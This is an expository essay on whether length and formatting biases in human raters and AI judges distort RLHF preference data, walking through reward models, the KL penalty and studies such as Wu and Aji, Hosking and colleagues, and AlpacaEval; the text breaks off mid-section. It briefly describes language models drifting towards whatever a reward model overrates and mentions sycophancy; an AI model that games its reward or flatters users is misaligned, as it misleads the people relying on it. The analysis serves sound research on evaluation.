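# Rater biases in human preference data: whether they compromise it, and what evidence would show that they do

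## How preference data is made, and what the claim against it says

Human preference data records which of two AI-written answers to a question people judged better. Developers collect many thousands of these judgments and adjust a language model to produce more of what people chose. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers use it mostly for tasks that have no answer key, such as writing an engaging story, because a program cannot easily check the result.

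Raters, the people who give the verdicts, often pick the longer answer, or the one with headings, bullet points and bold text. Language models often do the same when used as raters. Some researchers and companies conclude that the data is compromised. That conclusion rests on several separate claims, which are easier to tell apart after seeing how a rater's verdict is collected and used to train a model.

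### Collecting a preference pair

Preference data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt (the user's question or instruction), each pair with a label showing which answer the rater preferred. Lambert gives a toy example in *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF. One answer is just "Paris", and the other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. The rater picks the second. The label is the same whether the rater found the extra facts useful or just thought the answer looked more substantial.

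Real collection is more careful than this. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chipmaker Nvidia built an open dataset of 40,476 pairs. Nvidia took prompts from public collections of chatbot conversations and had two different models, from a pool of 17, answer each one. Two contractors supplied over 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Three to five raters judged each pair independently, on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could use a search engine but not an AI model.

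Wang and colleagues then cleaned the data by dropping any pair for which at least one rater had called both answers invalid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three scores that agreed most, discarded the pair if those scores were more than two points apart, and otherwise took their rounded average. They included pairs that averaged zero in the public release but did not use them for training.

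For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers at a time (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Ranking produces pairs quickly, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The contractors had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions, but they agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

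A label also carries limited information. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative on the screen. Both may be wrong. Most developers also discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only "chosen" and "rejected".

### Fitting a reward model

Tens of thousands of pairs cannot cover everything a model might write. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would choose among answers no rater has seen. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward.

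A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects these numbers to choices. If answer A has reward r_A and answer B has reward r_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference counts, so rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the rewards for answers written by their contractors averaged zero.

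To fit the reward model to the labels, the training program computes the probability that the current rewards assign to the rater's choice in each pair. The penalty for the pair is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. It is 0.31 if the model assigned the chosen answer a 73% chance, and 1.31 if it assigned 27%. The program then adjusts the model, pair after pair, to reduce the average penalty.

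The reward model is trained to predict which answers raters choose, not to measure quality. If raters choose longer answers more often, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model will give longer answers more reward, whether or not the extra length helps the reader.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling comparisons from many people produces a single score that depends on which raters were chosen and how their answers were combined, not a neutral human preference. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers.

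### Training the model against the reward

The language model usually starts by learning to imitate. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote example answers and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to produce similar ones. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training program changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The method is attractive because no human has to read these answers. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts at this stage and collected no new labels for them.

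Training a language model against the reward model is also dangerous, because the reward model only approximates the raters, and a language model trained hard enough against it will drift towards whatever it overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the language model's probabilities move away from their starting values. This is called the "KL penalty", after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

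If training worked perfectly, the final probability of each answer would be proportional to its original probability times exp(r/λ), where r is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. When λ is small, small differences in reward can greatly change what the model writes.

### Random error and systematic error

Raters misread, get tired and guess. How much this matters depends on whether their mistakes point in the same direction.

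Suppose 1,000 raters compare two equally good answers, one longer than the other. If each rater is about equally likely to choose either answer, independently of the others, about 500 will choose the longer one. In about 95% of repeats, the number would fall between 469 and 531. With 100,000 raters, the share choosing the longer answer would almost always be between 49.7% and 50.3%. These random errors average out, so a reward model that fitted the votes would give the two answers practically the same reward.

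If all 1,000 raters lean towards the longer answer, and each picks it with a probability of 60%, about 600 will choose it, give or take 30. With 100,000 raters, the range narrows to between 59.7% and 60.3%, but the estimate is still wrong. The reward model will give the longer answer an advantage of about 0.4 however many raters the developer hires, because the error is systematic.

The consequences are worse when the shorter answer is better. Suppose raters without the lean would choose it 55% of the time, and the lean lowers that by ten points, to 45%. A single rater becomes somewhat less reliable, but a majority vote of 1,000 raters goes from almost always picking the better answer to almost always picking the worse one.

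A bias in only some of the raters can shift the overall preference. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider a case in which a fifth of the labels come from raters whose choices have shifted by 15 percentage points. The overall preference then moves by three points, say from 50% to 53%, and collecting more labels doesn't correct it. That move corresponds to a reward difference of 0.12, which in the ideal solution above raises the odds of the favoured answer by a factor of exp(0.12/λ). This factor is a trivial 1.13 when λ is 1, but about 3.3 when λ is 0.1. The paper is about raters under stress, and it offers a hypothesis and a way to test it, but no evidence that such a shift has occurred. The same arithmetic applies to a bias towards longer answers.

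Ordinary quality control does little about biases that raters share. Keeping the three scores that agree most is a sensible way to filter out a careless rater, but if all five raters share a bias, they will tend to agree and the pair will pass. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement in their cleaned data (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). That is good evidence that little random error remains, but it doesn't show whether the raters have errors in common.

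Preference data is *structurally compromised* if the collection method distorts it in a way that more data collected by the same method would not fix. Noise alone does not qualify, because more data would fix it.

### The claim in five premises

The claim is several years old. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found that most of the improvement in reward during RLHF came from longer answers. They traced this mainly to reward models, which are easily influenced by length biases in preference data. *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation* (2024) examined 14 widely used preference datasets, found that the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones, and attributed this to human labelling. Surge AI, a data vendor with a commercial interest in the matter, makes a blunter claim about LMArena, a public website where visitors vote between two models'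 answers. It says that visitors skim for two seconds and click, and that the easiest way up the rankings is to write more and add bold headers and bullet points.

To get from observations like these to "the data is structurally compromised, and nobody knows how to repair it", one needs all of the following:

1. Raters favour the longer or more formatted answer even when the content is equal. (Longer answers often contain more, so a preference for them in ordinary data does not establish this.)
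2. This is a bias and not a reasonable wish. A cook may have good reason to want the recipe as numbered steps, and only the part of the preference that goes beyond such reasons counts as bias.
3. It holds beyond the raters studied, for instance among ordinary users and the people who label training data.
4. It reaches preference datasets strongly enough to change the models that developers train on them.
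5. Neither more data nor the known corrections remove it.

The premises can fail separately. If the second is false, a model that drifts towards longer answers is giving people what they want and RLHF is working as intended. If the third is false, the problem may belong to one crowd of online workers and say little about the contractors a large developer hires. (For the newest models, outsiders do not even know how much of the preference data comes from people and how much from AI.)

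The fifth premise makes two claims, and the first is easier to establish. If the labels lean systematically in one direction, simple arithmetic shows that collecting more labels of the same kind will not remove the lean. The second claim, that nothing else will remove it, does not follow. A developer who knows the size of the lean might subtract it from the reward, or pay for pairs of responses of equal length. Lambert, for example, accepts that biases in preference data pass easily into the final model, but considers length and formatting biases easier to detect and mitigate than sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them. Someone can hold this view and still accept the first four premises in full.

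### The separate claim about AI judges

An AI judge is a language model used to choose the better of two answers or to score a single answer. It does the rater's job for much less money. Some developers use AI judges to test finished models, and some use them to produce the preference data itself. Wang and colleagues note that the makers of two well-known datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, used GPT-4 instead of people to label the answers.

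An AI judge substitutes for human raters, so the obvious check is whether it agrees with them. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested three AI judges on deciding whether two records describe the same thing. It took the average score of two human annotators as the gold standard and reported correlations between 0.86 and 0.92. Agreement can be far lower on more subjective tasks. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an AI judge's scores correlated with the consensus of three human raters at 0.58 for image generation and only 0.17 for outreach. The same paper treats agreement among humans as the practical ceiling for any automated scorer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also uses humans as the standard when measuring bias. It defines an AI judge's formatting bias as the rate at which the judge picks the formatted answer minus the rate at which human annotators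 do.

All of this assumes that the human labels are sound, at least on the feature in question, which several researchers dispute. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues report strong biases towards lists, links, bold text and emojis in human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work by Chen and colleagues reporting that fake references and rich formatting sway both human and AI judges.

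A shared bias of this kind would be hard to detect. Suppose that in a set of answer pairs the formatting is of no value to the reader, so an unbiased judge would pick the formatted answer half the time, but an AI judge picks it 80% of the time. If human raters pick it 50% of the time, comparing the AI judge with them shows a bias of 30 percentage points. If human raters also pick it 80% of the time, the measured bias is zero.

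Adding more AI judges would not expose the problem either, because they can share a bias just as the 1,000 raters did. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) notes that the standard defences, such as combining several AI judges or reversing the order of the answers, deal with variation among the judges but leave their shared biases in place.

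The five-premise argument does not depend on the shared-bias claim, because a bias in human raters would affect the preference data just as much if AI judges lacked it. But if the claim is true, agreement between people and AI judges is not evidence that either is right about length or formatting.

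## When a preference for longer or formatted answers is a bias

Suppose someone asks how to treat a minor burn. One answer says to hold it under cool running water. Another adds how long to keep it there, what not to put on the burn and when to see a doctor. A rater has good reason to pick the second, longer answer. A cook likewise has good reason to prefer a recipe in numbered steps.

A count of how often raters choose the longer or more formatted answer therefore reveals little about bias, the part of the preference that goes beyond such reasons. There are three tests for it:

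1. Equal content: raters choose the longer or more formatted of two answers that say the same thing.
2. Correctness: raters choose a longer or better-presented answer that is wrong over a plainer one that is right.
3. Usefulness: the extra length or formatting does not help readers do what they wanted the answer for, such as making a decision or catching a mistake.

None of these is conclusive. Two answers of different lengths rarely say exactly the same thing, and good layout can help the reader even when they do. A rater who picks a wrong answer may have missed the error. Testing whether an answer was useful requires a measurable outcome, and a bedtime story or a letter of condolence has no obvious one.

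### Estimating the pull of length from ordinary votes

The cheapest approach skips the tests and works with votes that already exist. One can split the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula into two parts:

logit P(A beats B) = quality difference + b × length difference

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, P/(1 − P). The quality difference covers everything that makes A worth more to the reader than B, including ease of reading. If length is in hundreds of words, b measures the bias, which is how much each extra 100 words adds to the logit beyond what they are worth to the reader. The same equation works for formatting if we count headings or bold phrases instead of words. LMArena fits a regression of this general kind to its visitors' votes.

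Nobody observes quality directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 0.1 per 100 extra words, a small bias, and that A is 200 words longer than B. If the answers are equally good, the logit is 0.2 and A wins 55% of the time. But if every extra 100 words in this dataset also comes with 0.3 of real quality, A is better by 0.6, the logit is 0.8, and A wins 69% of the time. A researcher who leaves quality out of the regression will attribute the whole 0.8 to length and estimate b at 0.4, four times its true value.

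The same estimate could come from very different raters:

| True b | Quality gained per extra 100 words | b estimated without quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

The raters in the second row have no bias at all, and those in the third respond to nothing but length, yet their votes would look identical. In the last row the extra words are mostly padding, and the regression hides most of a large bias. (Real answers scatter around such trends. The scatter tends to shrink the estimates somewhat, but does not remove the confusion.)

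Adding a quality score to the regression helps only as far as the score captures quality. If a fact-checker's score accounted for 0.1 of the 0.3 in the first row, the other 0.2 would still be included in b, and collecting more votes would not remove it. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about reward models. If the negative reviews in a test set contain more typos than the positive ones, a comparison of average rewards will mix the effect of sentiment with the effect of typos, however large the test set. The paper reports that this problem substantially affects explanations of what leading reward models respond to.

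### Holding the content equal

The solution is to create pairs of answers that differ only in length or formatting, rather than rely on existing answers. The usual method is to have a language model rewrite an answer with an instruction such as "make this longer and change nothing else", but the model changes other things too.

Reber and colleagues showed this by having a language model reverse the sentiment of answers from a preference dataset and then reverse it back. The twice-rewritten answers should have received the same rewards as the originals, but the rewards shifted because rewriting had changed the text in other ways that affected the scores. They therefore compare the first rewrite with the second instead of with the original. If the rewriter fixes typos every time, neither version has any, so typos don't affect the comparison.

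This works if the rewriter makes the same incidental changes in both directions and if those changes add to the reward separately from the feature under study. The first condition looks reasonable for sentiment but more doubtful for length, since a model tends to add explanation when it lengthens an answer and has to remove content when it shortens one.

*Judging the Judges* uses a simpler design to apply the equal-content test to five AI judges. Its 50 "expansion pairs" each contain an answer and a longer version that elaborates but adds no new facts. A judge that assesses quality should call these a tie or lean slightly towards the original. Each of its "truncation pairs" sets a complete answer against a cut-down one, so the longer answer really is better. A judge that only counts words would choose the longer answer in both sets. The Claude model in the study leaned slightly towards the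 shorter answer in the expansion pairs (a score of −0.12, where positive numbers mean a lean towards length) and scored 0.96 for accuracy on the truncation pairs. The truncation pairs alone could not have shown whether it was choosing answers for their length or their quality.

The equal-content test is easy to set up for formatting, because one can remove the headings and bullet points without changing the words. The results are harder to interpret, because a rater who prefers numbered steps may find them easier to follow, which is a benefit. For length, the main difficulty is building a pair of answers that differ in length but not in content.

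### Length and information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that length is mostly a stand-in for how much information an answer contains. They treat the quality of an answer as the sum of two components, "desirability" and "information mass". Desirability is how acceptable the answer is regardless of length, and depends on factors such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is how much information the answer contains given the prompt. They measure it by conditional entropy, a statistical quantity that tends to grow with the number of words.

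Hu and colleagues tested the idea on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts on which a judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers and judged the comparisons. In one condition, they pasted GPT-4's answer three times in a row, which added length but no information, and the win rate fell below the 50% that the ordinary answers would get. Answers full of unrelated trivia scored far below 50%. The win rate rose when they asked for more detail and fell when they asked for concision.

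The pasted copies test whether a judge favors longer answers when the content is equal, and GPT-4 passed. Llama3-8B, a much smaller judge, gave the pasted copies a significantly higher win rate, so the test can detect a bias when one exists. The test is crude, though, because a judge that detects the same text appearing three times may still favor a padded paragraph.

Hu and colleagues also tested 25 human raters, who were professionals and researchers in the tech industry with expertise in language models. Five of them judged each batch of about 100 prompts. They preferred GPT-4's concise answers to the usual reference answers, which average 364 words, 10.8% of the time, and preferred its detailed answers 61.6% of the time. The researchers then generated new reference answers in five length bands and compared each answer with a reference from its own band. The concise answers won 29.6% of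 these comparisons and the detailed ones 56.0%. Matching for length therefore moved both win rates about halfway to 50%.

That half should not be called bias, because the matching removed differences in information along with differences in length. A reference answer of under 200 words contains less information than one of 364, and according to the authors, length affects the verdict mainly through information.

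Their account does not show that the raters are unbiased either, because information can be worthless to the reader. In one of their examples, which asks whether a tweet is offensive, GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words, while people chose a much shorter one. The long answer may well have had more information mass, but it was too much for the question. The decomposition explains why longer answers win, but it doesn't show how often the extra information is worth reading, and whether the preference is a bias depends on that.

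### Reversing which answer is longer

Lawyers' preferences are a good example of how hard it can be to separate length from quality. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce work for 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, by instructing it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six dimensions, such as analytical depth and precision. Practising lawyers then preferred the higher-level work in 66.9% of 1,530 pairwise comparisons.

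The higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, so no regression could separate length from quality in votes like these. The lawyers were clearly not just choosing the longer answer, or they would have picked the higher level almost every time. The size of the difference in length had no clear effect either, as they chose the higher level in 64.0% of the pairs with the smallest gaps (3 to 337 words) and in 65.7% of those with the largest (962 to 3,171 words). But they might still have leaned towards whichever answer looked longer.

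To find out, Yang and colleagues kept each excellent answer and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than the excellent answer by as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the target for the new version was 2,000. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 of these reversed pairs, all of which they had already seen in their original form.

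The excellent answers won 70.3% of these comparisons before the reversal and 43.7% afterwards, a drop of 26.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 41.1).

To divide the original preference between length and everything else, the authors use a simple model in which being longer helps the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. Let L be the contribution of length and Q the contribution of everything else:

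- before the reversal, the win rate is 50% + Q + L
- after the reversal, it is 50% + Q − L

Half the drop gives L, which is 13.3 points. The original advantage over chance was 20.3 points, so Q is 7.0 points and length is associated with about 66% of the advantage. Applying the logit formula to the same two win rates gives almost the same share, 65%. But the confidence interval for the share that remains after accounting for length is wide, from 5.8% to 56.5%, so length's share could be anywhere from about 44% to 94%. Even this interval ignores that judgments about the same task may be correlated.

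Yang and colleagues decline to call the 66% a bias. Their reasons are that good legal work often considers edge cases and competing readings, which takes space, and that regenerating an answer may change its quality as well as its length.

The second reason matters more than its brief mention suggests. A typical intermediate answer was about half as long as the excellent one, so the reversal roughly tripled its length. "Intermediate" describes the instructions the model received, and a model writing three times as much may well cover points that its first attempt missed. In that case the new answers were better than the old ones, and L includes a real gain in quality. But if the model only added padding, the new answers were worse and L understates the effect of length.

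The design is closest to the equal-content test, but instead of holding content fixed, it pairs greater length with lower intended quality. The results are good evidence that the lawyers' choices depended heavily on something that changes with length. A separate check of what the longer answers contained would be needed to show whether the lawyers were wrong to respond to it.

### Preferring a wrong answer

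A preference for wrong answers seems easier to condemn as a bias. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) applied the correctness test using 40 general-knowledge questions that need no special expertise. They had GPT-4 write 12 kinds of answer to each question, varying the length (about 100 or 50 words), the factual errors and the quality of the English, and edited answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions.

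Some of the errors were obvious. One answer with "major" errors recommended dealing with stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day and practicing "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Wu and Aji had 377 crowdworkers judge all 5,280 comparisons and 20 experts with master's degrees from English-speaking countries judge 200 of them. GPT-4 also judged the answers. Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Ratings start at 1,000, and a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

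| Type of answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Grammatical errors but factually correct, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |

The crowdworkers rated long answers with major errors slightly above short correct answers and correct answers in poor English. The 55-point lead over the short correct answers corresponds to winning 58% of the time, and the 10-point lead over the answers in poor English is practically a tie. The experts rated both kinds of correct answer well above the wrong ones.

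It is tempting to conclude that the crowdworkers were biased towards length and the experts were not, but the ratings suggest otherwise. Halving the length of a correct answer cost it 121 points with the crowdworkers and 133 with the experts. Major errors cost 66 points with the crowdworkers and 270 with the experts. The groups seem to differ mainly in how much they punished errors. (The experts' ratings rest on only 200 comparisons, and by a simple count of choices Wu and Aji found them the least drawn to long answers.)

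A follow-up supports this reading. When Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers to judge accuracy alone, short correct answers got a rating of 963 and short answers with major errors got 955. People who cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one even when asked only about accuracy are failing to check it, not sacrificing it for length.

The label is wrong whether the rater favored length or missed a factual error, but the cause affects the remedy. Subtracting a length bonus from the reward will not teach a reward model that ten cups of coffee a day is bad advice. Paying raters to check facts might, but it would not change any preference they have for longer answers.

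Choosing an imperfect answer can also be sensible. The experts rated a 100-word answer with one minor error, typically an invented name or a wrong number, above a correct 50-word answer (1137 against 1029). Many readers would make the same choice if the error did not matter to them. Wu and Aji consider some preference for length undesirable but expected, because level of detail was one of their criteria.

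In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) looked at what a single preference score misses. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 texts, most of them by AI models, for ten types of error, such as repetition, irrelevance and factual mistakes. A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality. The researchers estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, while factual errors and misstatements of information in the prompt lowered it much less.

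This is a version of the correctness test applied to many answers, and it has the same weakness as Wu and Aji's study because the error marks again came from crowdworkers. A second experiment showed how much those marks depend on tone. Hosking and colleagues told models to write either cautiously or assertively, then checked a sample of the answers themselves. They found factual errors in 12.5% of the cautious answers, where crowdworkers reported 7.1%, and in 24.6% of the assertive answers, where crowdworkers reported only 2.2%. Crowdworkers therefore reported fewer errors in the answers that contained about twice as many, even though they had been asked to look facts up.

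Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores rose with word count until repetition became a problem. They did not hold content constant, so the higher scores could reflect a reasonable preference for fuller answers.

More recently, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examined pairwise preferences between AI answers to clinical cases. The preferred answers were systematically longer, which the paper calls a verbosity bias. Answers that ranked higher on preference also tended to score lower on the safety-critical parts of a grading scheme, for both short and long case descriptions. The link between length and preference is a correlation, so the omitted-quality problem applies, although the study did measure at least one important part of quality, safety, and the preferred answers tended to do worse on it. The raters may have valued something else in the longer answers, or they may not have recognised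 the unsafe advice.

### Whether the reader does better

Measuring usefulness is the most direct test of whether a preference is a bias, because it doesn't depend on the rater's opinion. If longer explanations help people make better decisions, preferring them is reasonable, whatever the rater's reasons.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants an AI model's answer to a question and an explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Some questions were trivia, and others were multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects that most people cannot answer unaided. In the experiment on length, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths, with three levels of expressed confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer, even when the extra length did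 not make the answer more accurate.

That is a plausible mechanism for a real bias. A rater who cannot check an answer may treat a long explanation as a sign that it is right, though length is an unreliable sign. But Steyvers and colleagues asked how confident people were in one answer at a time, not which of two answers they preferred, so we can only infer that misplaced confidence biases labels.

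Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, tested whether the length of an AI's response helps people catch its mistakes. They gave 24 working professionals 15 items from a standard test of critical thinking, each with an analysis and a conclusion from GPT-5. In seven items, the researchers left the reasoning intact and planted an error in the conclusion. Participants had to say whether each response was correct. The responses ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into thirds by length.

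| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI response wrong | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| AI response right | 71% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 79% (54–93%) |

The figures are the estimated chances that a participant correctly judged the response, with 95% confidence intervals. Length made little difference when the AI was right. When it was wrong, participants caught the error about half the time in medium responses and much less often in short or long ones.

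Taken at face value, this would justify preferring a medium response to a short one and count against preferring a long one, but the evidence is thin. There were only seven wrong responses across the three length groups, just over two per group on average. Each item came in only one length, so the result would look the same if the planted errors in the medium group happened to be easier to spot. The statistical model allowed for differences in difficulty between items, but it can do this only roughly with so few items. The intervals for medium and long responses also overlap. The "long" responses were at most 150 words, less than half the average length of the AlpacaEval reference answers.

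Friedman and colleagues did not ask their participants which responses they liked, and none of the preference studies above checked whether the winning answer was more useful to its reader. Several of those studies suggest that extra length stops adding appeal at some point. Hosking's raters disliked repetition, and in Hu and colleagues' data GPT-4's preference peaked at answers of 600 to 800 words and then declined. Extra length presumably stops adding usefulness at some point too. The bias is the difference between those two lengths, and finding it would require measuring both preference and usefulness with the same readers and the same answers.

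## Whether crowdworkers and AI judges share these preferences

People and AI judges can share a preference for longer answers in three senses: both choose the longer answer more than half the time, both prefer it equally strongly, or both choose the same answer in the same pairs.

Two judges can have the same bias to the same degree and still disagree about most pairs, though researchers often treat sharing a bias and agreeing on individual pairs as one finding. Suppose a crowdworker and an AI judge each choose the longer answer in 64 of the same 100 pairs. They could agree on all 100 pairs, or on as few as 28. If their choices were unrelated, they would agree on about 54.

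Direction matters most for the claim that crowdworkers and AI judges share a bias, because comparing an AI judge with people hides the part of the bias they have in common. The strength of the bias in each determines how much of it the comparison still shows. Agreement on individual pairs matters to a developer who wants to replace raters with an AI judge.

### Crowdworkers in 2023

The *AlpacaEval* benchmark uses an AI judge, which its developers checked against people in 2023. For each of about 650 instructions, they had four workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdwork platform, compare two answers.

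| | Chose the longer answer | Chose the answer with a list | Matched the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 64% | 61% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4 judge | 68% | 69% | 69.2% |
| Rule: always choose the longer answer | 100% | – | 62.2% |

The first column covers pairs of answers whose lengths differ by more than 30 characters, and the second covers pairs in which only one answer contains a list. For the third column, the developers compared one worker's choice with the majority choice of the other three workers, and did the same for the GPT-4 judge and the rule.

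The crowdworkers and GPT-4 leaned the same way on both features, and GPT-4 leaned a little further. The difference on length is small compared with the effect of GPT-4's instructions. GPT-4 chose the longer answer 60% and 74% of the time with the prompts and settings of two earlier projects, so it could choose longer answers less or more often than the crowdworkers did.

In the third column, a rule that looks only at length predicted the majority almost as well as another crowdworker did. The crowdworkers must still have had something in common besides a preference for longer answers, such as a view of which answer was better or of which questions deserve a long answer. If each worker had responded only to length, independently choosing the longer answer 64% of the time, the majority of three would have chosen it about 70% of the time, and a single worker would have matched that majority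 in only 56% of pairs. The real workers matched it in 65.7%.

The rule also did badly at ranking models. *AlpacaEval*'s developers compared rankings of nine models with the ranking that human preferences produced. The correlation was 0.97 for the GPT-4 judge and only 0.27 for the rule. (Nine models are too few for a precise estimate, as the developers note, but the gap is large.)

None of these figures measures bias, because nobody matched the answers for content. The answers came from different models, and the models that wrote more or used lists may also have written better answers.

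The developers read through the workers' choices and found that the workers tended to put length and lists ahead of factual accuracy. They thought this might reflect how they had collected the judgments more than a general human bias, and noted that there were only 16 workers.

### Two studies with opposite answers

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, concluded that GPT-4 favors long answers more than people do. They took pairs from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset with one human label per pair, and asked GPT-4 which conversation was more helpful. GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they had chosen the longer answer, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. Saito and colleagues measured this gap with a score that is zero if a judge agrees with people equally often in both cases. GPT-4 scored 0.328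 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, reached the opposite conclusion with six AI judges. They used 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, the earlier name of LMArena, and 2,780 individually graded answers from a benchmark called BigGen Bench. In simplified form, their model is

judge's score = β × human preference + γ × length

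where β is how closely the judge's score follows human preference. If γ is zero, the judge and people value length equally. A negative γ means that the judge gives a longer answer less credit than people do. (The full model has dozens of other features, such as bold text and creativity, and for Chatbot Arena it uses the difference between the two answers.) The estimates of γ for length were negative for every judge on both datasets, from −0.39 to −0.83 on BigGen Bench and from −0.54 to −2.05 on Chatbot Arena. When the researchers split the Chatbot Arena questions into technical and non-technical ones, the differences between people and judges were no longer statistically significant for the technical ones, though that group was smaller.

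A judge can favor long answers and still have a negative γ, as long as people favor them more. The result still conflicts with Saito's and with the work of *AlpacaEval*'s developers, who later corrected their judge's scores for length to bring them closer to human rankings. Maia Polo and colleagues attribute the second conflict to the fact that they looked at individual answers, while the developers looked at rankings of whole models.

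There may be a simpler reason, which would cover Saito's result too. Suppose a person and an AI judge compare 100 pairs as follows:

| | Judge chose longer | Judge chose shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Person chose longer | 54 | 10 |
| Person chose shorter | 10 | 26 |

The person and the judge each chose the longer answer 64 times, so they favor length equally. If we sort the pairs by the person's choice, as Saito and colleagues did, the judge agreed in 54 of the 64 pairs where the person chose the longer answer (84%), but in 26 of the 36 where the person chose the shorter one (72%). This makes the judge appear to favor length more than the person does. Sorting by the judge's choice gives the same percentages, but makes the person appear to favor length more.

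The gap comes entirely from imperfect agreement and can be as large as the one Saito found. If both chose the longer answer 70% of the time and agreed on 65% of pairs, the gap would be 33 percentage points.

Maia Polo's method resembles the second way of sorting, because it predicts the human verdict from the judge's score and the features of the answer. Its model assumes that human preference and the measured features fully determine the judge's score. If the judge also makes errors unrelated to either, people will appear to value length more than the judge does even when they value it equally. The paper lists this kind of misspecification as the method's main limitation. This does not prove that either result is an artifact, but neither is good evidence about whether people or AI judges have the stronger preference.

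### Measuring people and judges separately

Researchers can avoid this problem by estimating each group's lean without using the other group's verdicts. Li, Zhou and colleagues did this with Chatbot Arena votes in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (2024). They scored each answer on 29 properties, such as friendliness, clarity and the absence of severe errors, and counted its words. For each type of question, they then fitted one regression to the human votes and a separate one to the choices of each of 32 language models.

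In chitchat and questions about values, length raised an answer's chances with people more than any other property did. In requests for advice, it was among the top three, along with rich information and good formatting. For GPT-4-Turbo, the absence of severe errors mattered most in both cases, and length was not among its top three in any of the nine groups of questions that the paper highlights.

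That suggests that people prefer longer answers more strongly than GPT-4-Turbo does, at least for some questions. But GPT-4-Turbo also supplied the error labels. If it mistakenly identified an error in an answer, it would both label the answer as flawed and vote against it. The regression would count this as sensitivity to errors, so it probably overstates how much real errors affect GPT-4-Turbo's votes.

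Later comparisons have not established whether people or AI judges have the stronger preferences. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which covers answers in Indian languages, found a slight preference for longer answers in both groups, a little stronger in people. The preference grew with the difference in length but weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words, possibly because very long answers in these languages contained gibberish.

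*MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared human and AI judgments of speech. Participants listened to two spoken replies in a conversation and chose the one that better showed a particular ability, such as reasoning or recognizing emotion. The researchers kept 1,602 of the 1,912 human comparisons after quality checks. Three AI judges also listened to recordings and chose between replies. The study defines "length bias" as the share of longer replies chosen minus the share of shorter replies chosen.

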